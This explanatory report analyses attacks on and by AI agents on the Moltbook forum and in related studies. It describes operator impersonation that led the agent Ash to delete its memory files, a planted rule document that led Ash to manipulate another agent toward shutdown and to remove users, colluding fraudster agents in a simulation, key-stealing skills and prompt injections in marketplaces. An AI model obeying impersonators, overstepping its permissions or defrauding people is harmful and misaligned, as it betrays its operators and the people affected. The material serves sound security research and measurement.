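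The most damaging results came from impersonating the operator. When a researcher changed his Discord display name to that of the agent Ash's operator in a channel they had already used, Ash noticed that the user ID was different and refused. He then opened a new private channel under the same name, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted him. On his orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and character, and it let him reassign administrative access.

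In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. He could edit the document at any time, and he added "holidays" that required agents to behave in a certain way. On one of these days, Ash sent Flux a manipulative email to try to get Flux to shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and shared the link with another agent without being asked.

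This is the closest the study comes to one agent coercing another, and a person was behind it. Once Ash had accepted the document, the researcher no longer needed to persuade it to follow each new instruction. Moltbook's heartbeat file has the same weakness.

Crude claims of authority did much worse. A researcher tried fake system broadcasts, orders hidden in an image, false configuration commands and tags that claimed administrator rights. The agent refused them all, including more than 14 variations of the last approach, and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Another researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real operator and saying that an impostor had taken over the operator's accounts. Both refused. They then checked the story by asking the supposedly stolen Discord account, which proves nothing because a thief would also have said that all was well.

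Shapira and colleagues infer from the refused tags that agents respond more to the substance of a request than to its format or the authority it claims. The display-name case doesn't fit that explanation well, because a claimed identity was enough to make Ash wipe its own files. Perhaps the agents had learned to recognise imitation machine commands as a trick, but had not learned to doubt a plausible message from a person. The underlying model may also matter, since the worst failures involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, while both agents that rejected the stolen-account story ran on Claude. There were too few agents to separate these two explanations.

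The same study has a better example of agents correcting each other than any in the Moltbook data. A researcher separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file. Mira did it and Doug refused. When their operator reminded both to check their email, they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel, and Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them. Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests from the researcher. The correction came after Mira had obeyed, and it depended on a shared channel and an operator's reminder. Such an exchange is much less likely on Moltbook, where most comments get no answer.

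### Does a crowd or a title make agents comply?

Most demands for obedience come from one account, but an operator who controls several accounts can make a demand look like the view of many. Conformity experiments test how much this apparent agreement could increase compliance. They build on psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 study, in which people went along with a group's unanimous wrong answer in about 32% of the critical trials.

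*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, an early benchmark for conformity in groups of language models. The test in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) closely follows Asch's conformity experiments. It shows a model seven earlier participants choosing the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question, then requires the model to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. An operator with seven accounts could recreate this setup under a Moltbook post.

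*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compares the answer each model first gives alone with the answer it gives after reading that several peer models all chose something else. When models abandoned their first answer, they mostly switched to the group's choice. If the pressure had merely made them unsure, their new answers should have been more mixed.

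The paper measures resistance, which is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it accepts its peers' correct answer after making a mistake. According to its title, the known remedies improve one but reduce the other. This complicates protecting agents from demands for obedience, because an agent that had learned to ignore its peers might also have ignored Doug's warning.

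Claiming rank seems to add little to compliance. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) presented eight models with a norm and varied the authority behind it, from a casual mention by a few people to an order from the top of an organisation. Average conformity stayed between 80% and 88% at every level, with no trend. It differed significantly between models and between subject areas, but barely correlated with model capability (0.07). The paper concludes that models react to the mere statement of a norm. If that holds on a forum, KingMolt didn't need to claim to be king, and a remark that agents there usually upvote KingMolt would have worked as well.

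The models differed so much that a modest effect of rank could have gone unnoticed, and *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* notes that earlier studies of authority disagree on whether the challenger's standing matters. A norm that an experimenter supplies as part of a task may also carry more weight than one in a stranger's post, so the result doesn't imply that 80% of Moltbook's agents would obey a sovereign. A model also gives up nothing by going along with a norm or changing an answer, whereas it may have learned to refuse requests for things like API keys.

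### Which demands lead to action

Agents have acted most readily on requests that looked like ordinary work, such as listing files, sending emails or following rules they had helped the requester write. In Zenity Labs' link experiment on Moltbook, agents likewise opened a link in a plausible story about agent coordination and largely ignored posts that read like commands. Impersonating the operator, or getting an instruction into a document the agent already follows, works even better, because the agent then has no reason to think the demand comes from a stranger.

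These studies document no case of an agent submitting to a king or abandoning its guidelines in response to a royal proclamation or liberation manifesto, though such posts drew votes of doubtful origin and a lot of discussion. The success of fake system messages is harder to judge. The agent in Shapira and colleagues' test consistently refused them, but that was only one agent, and Moltbook has thousands running on many different setups. An attacker who can reach them all doesn't need a high success rate. If 1% of the 33,790 agents active on Moltbook's busiest day had obeyed a request for their credentials, the attacker would have obtained 338 sets of credentials.

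## How do token promotion and other frauds work among agents?

An agent needs only a crypto wallet to create a token, and no step requires a person. Whoever knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, controls the wallet. A bank checks its customers' identities, but a blockchain checks only the key. An agent that keeps the key in a file can therefore buy, sell and issue tokens like anyone else.

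Many launches go through sites such as pump.fun, which creates a token on the Solana blockchain and sets its early price by a formula that rises with each purchase (a bonding curve). Other services are built for agents. In *I Audited MoltX's Skill File. It's an AI Agent Trojan Horse*, sebayaki claims to be an agent called Clawd that built a free token launcher for other agents. Agents could also claim units of some tokens by publishing the one-line Moltbook posts described earlier. For a token called CLAW, the post contains the name of a standard ("mbc-20"), an operation ("mint", or create new units) and the token's name. The standard appears to copy BRC-20, a Bitcoin scheme in which outside software reads such messages and tracks who owns what.

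A new token earns nothing, so its price depends on how many people want it, and the promoter's main job is to attract buyers. Agents are well suited to this because they can post all day, from many accounts, at little cost. They can also be the buyers. An agent with a wallet can buy tokens without asking its operator, and on a forum it reads other agents' advertisements at every heartbeat (its scheduled check-in). The wallet also makes the agent a target for theft, because a skill it installs may be able to read the file that holds the wallet's key.

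The best-known precedent is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey ran on X in 2024. That October, an anonymous person created a token called GOAT, which the bot then praised repeatedly. Within weeks, the token's market value passed $1 billion. Ayrey still ran the bot's accounts.

### How a pump-and-dump takes the buyers' money

In a pump-and-dump, people who already hold a token talk up its price and then sell to the buyers they have attracted. Many tokens trade against a pool, a program that holds a stock of the token and a stock of money (usually another crypto asset) and trades with anyone. A constant-product pool sets its prices by keeping the product of the two stocks fixed:

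$$x \cdot y = k$$

Here x is the number of tokens in the pool, y is the number of dollars, and the price per token for a very small purchase is y/x. Suppose a pool with no fees starts with 1,000,000 tokens and $10,000, and the promoter holds another 500,000 tokens outside it.

| Step | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $0.01 |
| Buyers spend $10,000 | 500,000 | $20,000 | $0.04 |
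| Promoter sells 500,000 tokens | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $0.01 |
| Buyers sell 500,000 tokens | 1,500,000 | $6,667 | $0.0044 |

The buyers' $10,000 doubles the dollars in the pool, so the tokens in it must halve, and the buyers receive 500,000. They paid an average of $0.02 per token and the price is now $0.04, so they may think they have doubled their money. The promoter then sells 500,000 tokens and takes $10,000 from the pool. When the buyers sell, they get back about $3,333, a loss of about $6,667.

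The rest of the promoter's $10,000 comes from whoever supplied the pool's original dollars, since the pool now holds $3,333 less. If the promoter supplied those dollars too, its gain equals the buyers' loss.

Who loses depends on the order of sales. If the buyers had sold before the promoter, they would have recovered their full $10,000. An agent that checks the market only at a half-hourly heartbeat will often sell too late.

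The example also shows why a token's market value is a poor guide to the money at stake. Market value is the price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, here 1,500,000. When buyers spend $10,000, it rises from $15,000 to $60,000. The pool then holds only $20,000 that anyone could take out.

An insider can also profit by buying just before everyone else, which is called front-running. In the example, an insider who spends the first $5,000 gets 333,333 tokens, while the people who spend the next $5,000 get 166,667. The insider can then sell its tokens for $8,000, after which the others can sell theirs for only $2,000.

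Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a token promotion scheme in a ClawHub skill called letssendit during an investigation from February to May 2026. The skill instructed agents to pool SOL, Solana's currency, in the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy the SENDIT token at the lowest price before passing any on to them. The token then went on public sale on pump.fun, where outsiders could mistake the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 does not say how many agents joined or how much they paid, and it describes the final sell-off only as something the operator could do. OpenClaw deleted the skill after Unit 42 reported it.

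### MOLT and CLAW

MOLT was probably the most heavily traded token connected with Moltbook. It appeared alongside the site on Base, a blockchain network run by the crypto exchange Coinbase. DL News' *What is Moltbook?* reported that its market value reached $93 million before the price fell by 75% and then recovered slightly. According to a widely repeated figure, it had earlier risen more than 1,800% in one day. Such a rise is less impressive for a new token, which starts from almost nothing. In the example pool, purchases of about $33,600 would produce the same percentage increase.

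DL News could not confirm that Moltbook's team issued the MOLT token or had any connection with it. Strangers often name tokens after whatever is in the news. In 2021, somebody launched a token called SQUID without Netflix's involvement while the Netflix series *Squid Game* was becoming popular. DL News does not identify who sold MOLT near its peak price, so it isn't known who profited.

There is little sign that agents drove the price of the MOLT token. In data covering the days of the boom, Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that only 35 of 137,485 forum posts were explicitly about the token. The publicity that DL News describes came from people and companies on X, including Base's official account and the crypto billionaire Justin Sun.

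CLAW posts, by contrast, filled the forum itself. Accounts under 136 names posted the same minting message 2,411 times, about 18 times each. Zhang, Mei and colleagues consider this the clearest case of financial manipulation on Moltbook and evidence of a puppet cluster. But agents that want units of CLAW presumably have to post that exact line, so 136 unconnected operators could have produced the same result. The researchers add that the busiest crypto accounts belong to the puppet clusters they identified, but this is partly circular because they used duplicate posts as one of the signals to identify clusters. They also don't show that anyone sold CLAW at a profit or lied about it, and without evidence of either, the minting is better described as spam than fraud.

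Crypto made up a large share of early content on Moltbook. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Norwegian research laboratory Simula put crypto activity at 19.3% of a sample of 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments. The sample covered 28 to 31 January, before Moltbook had a filter for crypto posts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found crypto keywords in 55.5% of posts, but their search also matched "MOLT", which appears in the platform's own name.

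Neither figure measures the rate of fraud, and the share of economic posts that were scams is disputed. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* says the 19% includes posts about AI-driven finance in general. It also says some coins followed a pump-and-sell pattern, but doesn't count them. It warns that users may lose money if their agents take part.

### Malicious skills

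A malicious skill can steal a wallet's key directly, without persuading the owner to buy anything. The 14 fake trading tools that Nolan reported in the first days were part of a much larger wave. By early February the security company Koi Security had documented 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, according to Unit 42, while Bitdefender had found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed. Another company, Straiker, put the share at around 5%, including skills that were dangerous but not malicious. These companies checked different sets of skills, and neither percentage measures how often people installed the skills they flagged.

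A typical malicious skill listed another program as a supposed requirement. Its instructions gave the agent a command in encoded text, which a person skimming the file could not read. Running the command downloaded Atomic macOS Stealer, which copies passwords and other data from the victim's computer. A separate group of skills, posing as tools for betting on Polymarket, sent the victim's private keys to the attacker through Telegram.

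The attackers adapted when ClawHub began to scan skills. In one skill, they put the malicious command at the start of a file and added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, because many scanners skip very large files. The skill was still available in mid-May.

Some skills make money for their publishers without stealing anything. One called money-radar offered advice on banks, brokers and crypto exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to always give the links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The target was the agent's own operator, who would have received hidden advertising as advice from a trusted assistant.

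### Free offers and false institutions

The post offering free access to Claude Opus 4.5, described earlier, would have let a stranger's server read an agent's requests. *When Agents Talk* notes that such a server can also return altered answers. Because an agent acts on its model's answers, whoever writes them could direct the agent completely.

Some frauds pose as institutions and exploit agents' readiness to follow sign-up procedures. One post offered a three-minute guide to registering as a "MoltGov citizen". The first step was to install a skill that, according to *When Agents Talk*, stole API keys and added the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Another post invited agents to join a "Hospital" with a single command, which downloaded a script from an unknown server and ran it.

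The largest group of malicious posts in the same study advertised automated trading signals (tips on when to buy and sell). Two accounts wrote all of these roughly 207 posts. Another group, about half that size, linked to crypto scams and came from 112 accounts, or roughly one post per account. That pattern would fit one operator who discards each account after use, but it would also fit 112 separate spammers.

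Other scams start with a story. Zenity Labs describes an account that claimed that its human had abused it and that it was publishing his private key in revenge. Agents that looked into the story found the account's other threads, which contained instructions for stealing crypto. Some agents noticed the scam and warned others.

A newcomer could meet several of these schemes at once. For *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026), a researcher at the security company Tenable joined the forum disguised as an agent. Her first post in the general community immediately drew three replies. One invited her to join a "church" by running an installation command, another asked for her crypto wallet so that she could win a bet, and the third promoted a marketplace for bots. She saw no sign that agents were being compromised in bulk, although someone watching the forum would not see most thefts.

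### Has one agent sold a scam to another?

*Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026), an investigation for Straiker, describes the closest documented case, an account called BobVonNeumann. The account presented itself as an AI agent and recommended a skill, bob-p2p-beta, to other agents on Moltbook. The skill was presented as a marketplace where agents could sell each other access to online services. Its instructions were to save their Solana private keys in an unencrypted file, buy a token called BOB and send all payments through a particular server. The same publisher also released an image-generation skill, possibly to look respectable.

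Somalkar and Regalado traced the money on the blockchain, where transfers are public. The wallet behind the payment server had received its funds from the wallet that created BOB, so one party seems to have controlled both. The server listed no services, so agents could buy only the token.

It is doubtful whether BobVonNeumann was an agent. The token dates from 1 December 2024, almost a year before the first version of OpenClaw, so somebody apparently attached an old token to a new story. Somalkar and Regalado, whose data include this date, give a weaker reason. They argue that a person must have been behind BobVonNeumann because creating wallets and renting servers requires people, but an agent can create a wallet by itself.

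It is also unclear whether any agent bought BOB because of the posts. The token's market value was about $2,400, so there can't have been much left to take, though earlier buyers may have lost more. Somalkar and Regalado, whose employer sells protection against this kind of attack, say that criminals are already using it widely, but they don't name any victims or say how much was lost. Unit 42 doesn't say how much was lost to letssendit either.

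The self-described agent sebayaki, which has the token launcher, says an attacker drained its wallet by abusing an Ethereum feature that lets a wallet hand control to outside code. The article is self-published, and its opening doesn't state how much was taken or connect the theft to another agent's advertising. Losses of this kind could be common without becoming known, because an operator who finds an empty wallet may not be able to tell which skill or post caused the loss.

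### Fraud by cooperating agents in a simulation

Field data rarely show whether a scam worked, so the main evidence on how easily agents can defraud each other comes from experiments. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all language-model agents. Their material covered 28 types of fraud, including false investments, jobs and charities. The fraudsters posted in public, drew users into private chats, tried to win their trust and finally asked for money. They were told to deceive as many users as possible, but could choose their own tactics and decide whether to work together. The study therefore measures how well models can commit fraud, not whether they would do so unprompted.

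When fraudsters running on the model DeepSeek-R1 could cooperate through a private channel, they defrauded 41% of the users, compared with 17% without it. The share of private chats that ended in a payment was 60.2% with the channel and 35.0% without it.

The main comparison of models, in which the users always ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, included these results:

| Fraudsters' model | Users defrauded | Private chats that led to payment |
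|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model in private chats, but DeepSeek-R1 defrauded more than twice as many users because it also kept its scams visible in public. DeepSeek-R1's agents wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's, and new comments brought old posts back into users' feeds. Its agents also targeted the same users, with 41% of users receiving private messages from at least two of them, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3. Llama-3.1-405B often declined to take part, by choosing to do nothing, while the other models almost never refused.

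Small differences in the table mean little. Llama-3.1-405B apparently defrauded 4% of users without a single successful chat, although the researchers say payments take place in private. The paper also gives different figures for the same DeepSeek-V3 result against 100 users, ranging from 11% to 18%.

The success of the fraud depended as much on the users' model as on the fraudsters'. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-V3, switching the users to the larger Qwen-2.5-72B cut the share who were defrauded from 11% to 4%, and switching them to DeepSeek-V3 cut it to 1%. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor forecast of how current models would behave as either fraudsters or users.

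Having more users per fraudster also lowered the share of users defrauded, from 12% with 100 users to 7.5% with 200 and 1.4% with 500. But the number of victims rose from 12 to 15 when the number of users doubled to 200, and fell to 7 with 500.

Ren and colleagues tried three defences against DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters, who defrauded 15% of users without them:

- Warning labels on scam posts and in private chats lowered the figure to 10%. That is within the variation between runs, so the labels may have done nothing.
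- A monitoring agent that removed suspicious accounts lowered it to 3%. It caught about three quarters of the fraudsters and removed no ordinary users.
- Asking all users to share warnings about scams lowered it to 2%, and asking only half of them worked nearly as well.

The share of private chats that led to payment rose from 45.8% to 50.0% with the warning labels. This increase is too small to support Ren and colleagues' interpretation that the fraudsters adapted to the labels.

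The fraudsters succeeded far more often in long conversations. DeepSeek-R1 got money in 10.8% of chats limited to five rounds and in 60.2% of those that could run to 40. On Moltbook, public threads almost never go that deep, and Tenable notes that an agent needs human approval to start a private conversation. This may be one reason the frauds found there rely on a single step, such as installing a skill, instead of slowly winning an agent's trust.

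### How buying agents respond to manipulation

Marketplaces also give fraudsters an opening, because a shopping agent already intends to pay someone. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which some agents represented customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. It searched the listings, exchanged messages with businesses, received their offers and paid for one.

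To test manipulation, the researchers planted false text in a business's description. Some versions claimed awards or thousands of happy customers, and one warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others contained prompt injections, such as a fake system instruction to always choose that business. They then measured how many of three possible payments went to the business with the planted text.

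Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to all the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted well, though a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the manipulator. The two small models also believed false awards and made-up claims of popularity. A cheap model that handles payments is therefore much easier to defraud than the best results suggest.

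Businesses could exploit a weakness in even the resistant models without making false claims. When several businesses made offers, agents took the first in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though in their mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, it was 4.5-fold. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, the value that customers got from their purchases fell by 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

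A fraudster could exploit both habits by filling a marketplace with listings and answering every request within a second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored every manipulative description, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time. The experiment did not include sellers who took the money and delivered nothing. Its agents also could not learn from earlier purchases or consult reviews, so it does not show how often such a seller would succeed against buyers who can remember being cheated.

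## How is such behaviour detected and counted?

Most figures for coercion and fraud on Moltbook come from labelling posts one by one. There are too many posts for people to read, so researchers usually label a sample by hand and use software to label the rest. The resulting percentages depend on what the labels mean, how often the software errs, and how many of the posts a single operator wrote.

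### A scale for harmful posts

Jiang and colleagues devised a five-level scale that later studies reused. Its levels, with their shares of the 44,376 posts they labelled, are:

- Safe (73.01%): ordinary discussion.
- Edgy (8.41%): irony, exaggeration or mild provocation that does no harm.
- Toxic (10.44%): insults, harassment and hate speech.
- Manipulative (6.71%): pressure on other agents, including obedience demands, love-bombing, fear appeals and anti-human rhetoric.
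- Malicious (1.43%): scams, leaks of private data and instructions for abuse.

Most coercion belongs in the manipulative level and most fraud in the malicious one. Influence-seeking has no level of its own.

The three harmful levels add up to 18.6%. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites the same study for a figure of 27%, which is correct only if edgy posts count as harmful, and the definition of the edgy level rules that out.

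To test the scale, two trained coders separately labelled 100 posts. Jiang and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each coder calls 73% of posts safe and the rest unsafe, they would agree by chance on 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61% of posts. A kappa of 0.44 would then mean that they agreed on 78% of posts, and a kappa of 0.75 would mean that they agreed on 90%.

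The coders' first labels for harmfulness agreed with a kappa of 0.44. After they discussed the unclear cases, revised the codebook and relabelled the same posts, kappa rose to 0.75. Some of that improvement could come from remembering the discussion, so the 281 posts they had not yet seen are a better test. Kappa on those posts was 0.71. This suggests that two people can apply the scale fairly consistently, but only after agreeing on detailed rules.

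GPT-5.2 then labelled the same 381 posts and matched the coders on 350 of them (91.86%), so the researchers used it for the whole dataset. This accuracy is less impressive given that a program that called every post safe would have been right about 73% of the time. It is also weak evidence of how well the model detects malicious posts. At a rate of 1.43%, a random sample of 381 posts would contain only five or six of them, and a model could miss them all and still score 98%.

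### Three estimates

Three studies have applied nearly identical definitions of manipulative and malicious content to Moltbook, with different results:

| Study | Dates in 2026 | What it labelled | Method | Manipulative | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 27–31 January | 44,376 posts | Language model, tested on 381 posts | 6.71% | 1.43% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 28 January–13 February | 228,684 posts | Language model in two steps, with some human review | 12.88% | 1.48% |
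| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments | Similarity to posts already labelled | 17.3% | 7.2% |

*When Agents Talk* used a language model to separate benign posts from the rest, then sort the rest into toxic, manipulative and malicious. It had no edgy level, so a mildly provocative post had to count as either benign or harmful. This may be one reason its manipulative share is almost double the share Jiang and colleagues found. The manipulative class may also be too broad, according to the paper, and human reviewers who checked about 400 posts disagreed with the model most often over this class.

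A cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts that the model flagged as malicious, which should have removed many false alarms. Still, the second-largest group of these posts is 181 that predicted the collapse of civilisation. They may be misinformation, but they are not scams or technical attacks.

Zerhoudi and colleagues instead turned each post and comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a point close to texts with similar content. They used the posts that Jiang and colleagues had labelled to calculate 20 typical points, called centroids, for each level of the scale. They then gave each new text the level of its nearest centroid.

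This method probably overstates how common the rare levels are. The safe level had 32,399 example posts and the malicious level had 633, but each got 20 centroids. A text halfway between a safe and a malicious centroid is therefore equally likely to get either label, even though safe posts were 51 times as common among the examples. Zerhoudi and colleagues report no accuracy for these labels. They also say that two human experts labelled all the example posts, but people had labelled only 381 of them.

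The results differ most for economic content, such as posts about tokens and trading. Jiang and colleagues classed 6.34% of it as malicious, and Zerhoudi and colleagues 48.46%. Part of the increase may be real, because crypto spam grew after January and the later study includes comments. But some honest posts may also have been mislabelled, because an embedding captures a text's topic better than its honesty. About 254 of the 633 malicious examples were economic posts, so many malicious centroids probably lie among texts about tokens and wallets, and honest posts on those subjects would fall near them too. Economic posts also repeat a few templates, such as the one-line CLAW messages, so the same labelling error can be repeated across thousands of copies.

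The figures for politics suggest the same fault. The share of political content counted as safe fell from 39.74% in the first study to 0.22% in the later one, about 17 of 7,642 items. Agents are unlikely to have almost stopped writing harmless posts about politics.

About 1.5% is therefore a better estimate than 7.2% for the share of posts in the forum's first weeks that were malicious. The share that were manipulative is much less certain, because estimates differ by a factor of two even among studies that used language models to judge each post.

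### Why most flagged posts can be harmless

Rare behaviour is difficult to count even with a good classifier. Suppose that 1.43% of posts really are malicious, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of all other posts. These error rates are invented for the example. Out of 100,000 posts:

- 1,430 are malicious, and the classifier flags 1,287 of them.
- 98,570 are not malicious, and the classifier flags about 4,929 of them.

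The classifier flags 6,216 posts, or 6.2% of the total, which is more than four times the true share of malicious posts. About a fifth of the flagged posts are malicious. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts instead of 5%, it would flag 2.3% of all posts, and more than half of those would be malicious.

The same arithmetic applies to the gap between the three studies. A classifier that caught 90% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones would turn a true share of 1.43% into the 7.2% that Zerhoudi and colleagues report, without any change in agents' behaviour.

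Searches for keywords and text patterns have a similar problem, and their results depend heavily on the pattern. Riegler and Gautam of Simula found prompt injections in 506 of the 19,802 posts in their January sample (2.6%). Zhang, Mei and colleagues ran a detector on an archive from the same two researchers that covered more days. It found 15,915 attack instances and classed 3.7% of them as prompt injection, or about 590 in 483,065 posts and comments (0.12%).

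Zhang, Mei and colleagues also scanned separately for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents. If their API injection class were counted as prompt injection, the attack detector's total would rise from 590 to more than 10,000. None of these numbers is the true count of injections, and a rise from one study to another could come entirely from a different choice of search patterns.

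For leaked credentials, researchers can check whether a match is genuine. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys. Zerhoudi and colleagues, using narrower patterns on a larger dataset, found 18 matches for private keys and credentials for AWS, GitHub, Google Cloud and Stripe. None worked when they tested them, though some owners may have cancelled their keys by then.

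### Signs that accounts work together

An operator with many accounts can publish posts that look harmless individually, so researchers also compare accounts with each other. *The Moltbook Illusion* points out that methods from human social networks try to find bots among people, while every account on Moltbook is supposed to be a bot. These methods therefore need some adjustment. Timing can help tell people from agents, but two automated accounts may still have different operators.

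Duplicate text is the simplest sign. Jiang and colleagues compared the embeddings of all posts, grouped the posts that were almost the same, and kept groups of at least ten. Most of the large groups came from very few accounts, often just one, and in many of them the average gap between posts was under ten seconds. Groups with many accounts were usually smaller and had longer gaps between posts.

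Zhang, Mei and colleagues looked for four signals: duplicate text, names that differ only by a number, accounts that reply to themselves, and overlapping hours of activity. To measure overlap, they divided time into ten-minute windows and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of windows in which both accounts were active divided by the number in which at least one was:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

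Suppose account A is active in the windows starting at 9:00, 9:30, 10:00 and 10:30, and account B in those starting at 9:00, 9:30, 10:00 and 11:00. Both accounts are active in three windows and at least one is active in five, so the index is 3/5, or 0.6. The researchers treated any index above 0.5 as a signal and found 160 pairs above that threshold. The closest match was between VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, which overlapped in 61 of 64 windows.

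Timers can make unrelated accounts active at the same times. Two agents that each act exactly every four hours, Moltbook's original interval, have a 1-in-24 chance of falling in the same ten-minute window every time. At 30-minute intervals, the chance is 1 in 3. A long record of two accounts being active at the same irregular times would be much better evidence of a common operator than a high index alone.

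The 3,734 accounts (13.7%) mentioned earlier each showed at least one of the four signals. That figure can't support the researchers' conclusion that nearly one in seven agents belongs to a coordinated campaign, because it includes 1,183 accounts that replied to themselves, which an agent may do just to add something under its own post. If none of those showed another signal, excluding them would lower the count to 2,551, or 9.4%. Only 20 accounts had three or more signals. However, an operator who gives each account a different name, schedule and style would escape all four tests.

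### Coordinated bursts in MoltGraph

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looks for groups of accounts that converge on the same post. Its dataset, released in March, covers 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments from 28 January to 26 February, and stores the forum as a network of timestamped actions. The paper defines a coordination episode as at least five agents engaging with the same post or comment within ten minutes, and merges overlapping episodes.

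This produced 5,479 episodes on posts, with an average of 8.8 agents each. To see whether coordinated posts got more attention, Mukherjee and colleagues compared each one with other posts from the same community and about the same time. Coordinated posts had 506% more engagement in their first five days, or about six times as much. When the researchers excluded accounts linked to the platform itself, the difference was 365%.

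Some of this difference is built into the definition. A post counts as coordinated only if at least five agents engaged with it, while the average post in the dataset had 1.8 comments. A post could also have become popular first, and agents may then have converged on it because the feed was already showing it to them. Five agents could also respond quickly without a common plan if many agents comment automatically on new posts. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 52.3% of first comments arrived within a minute of the post.

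Mukherjee and colleagues accept that the association they found does not prove that coordination caused the attention. They tried six definitions of coordination, requiring three, five or seven agents within five or ten minutes. Engagement was higher under all six, by 352% to 506%, but the headline figure comes from the definition with the largest effect.

The paper's figure for visibility is more doubtful. It reports that coordinated posts appeared 243% more often in 31 copies of the feed, saved about twice a day. Those copies contain 3,100 appearances in total, so they can show at most 3,100 different posts. Yet the paper also reports that 87% of the 5,479 coordinated posts, or about 4,800, appeared at least once.

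The dataset is also meant for training detectors. It labels a burst as suspicious if Moltbook marked the post as spam, and no person checked those labels. A detector trained on them would partly learn to reproduce the output of Moltbook's spam filter, including its mistakes.

### How one operator distorted the figures

According to Jiang and colleagues, the most harmful hour of Moltbook's first days began at 16:00 UTC on 31 January. They classed 4,995 of that hour's posts as harmful, or 66.71%, which implies a total of about 7,488. They compare the agents to a crowd whose members lose their individual judgement, and suggest that a post from 15:13, "$SHIPYARD - We Did Not Come Here to Obey", may have contributed to the harmful posting.

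*When Agents Talk* gives a simpler explanation. At 16:06 that day, the account Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts within one minute, repeating a slogan that offered "Karma for Karma" and ended with "No more humans". Another 1,019 posts, from the "Hello all!" campaign described earlier, followed at 16:33 and 16:34. Both campaigns came from Hackerclaw and thehackerman. A first test of the slogan had appeared at 04:24, almost 11 hours before the SHIPYARD post, so that post can't have inspired the campaign.

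The two studies appear to describe the same flood of posts. Jiang and colleagues found a group of 4,535 nearly identical posts by Hackerclaw, and the account, slogan and hour all match those in the other study. The 464-post difference could come from their similarity threshold or from gaps in either collection. The totals are also compatible, since the two bursts would account for 6,018 of the hour's 7,488 posts and leave a plausible 1,470 for everyone else. Confirming the match would require comparing individual posts.

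Leaving out that single hour changes the results of Jiang and colleagues considerably:

| Level | All posts | Without the hour from 16:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| All harmful posts | 18.6% | 8.8% |

About 86% of all the toxic posts in the study date from that hour. Most of the posts behind the 10.4% are copies of one slogan, so the figure does not mean that one agent in ten was abusive. The malicious share barely changes, which is another reason to trust it more than the other figures.

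The flood also makes two studies' results look closer than they are. *When Agents Talk* classed 18.28% of posts as harmful, and Jiang and colleagues classed 18.6%. Without the peak hour, Jiang and colleagues' figure falls to 8.8%. The campaigns' 7,179 posts make up only 3% of the larger dataset used in *When Agents Talk*, so removing them would lower its figure only to 15.6%, even if the study had classed all of them as harmful.

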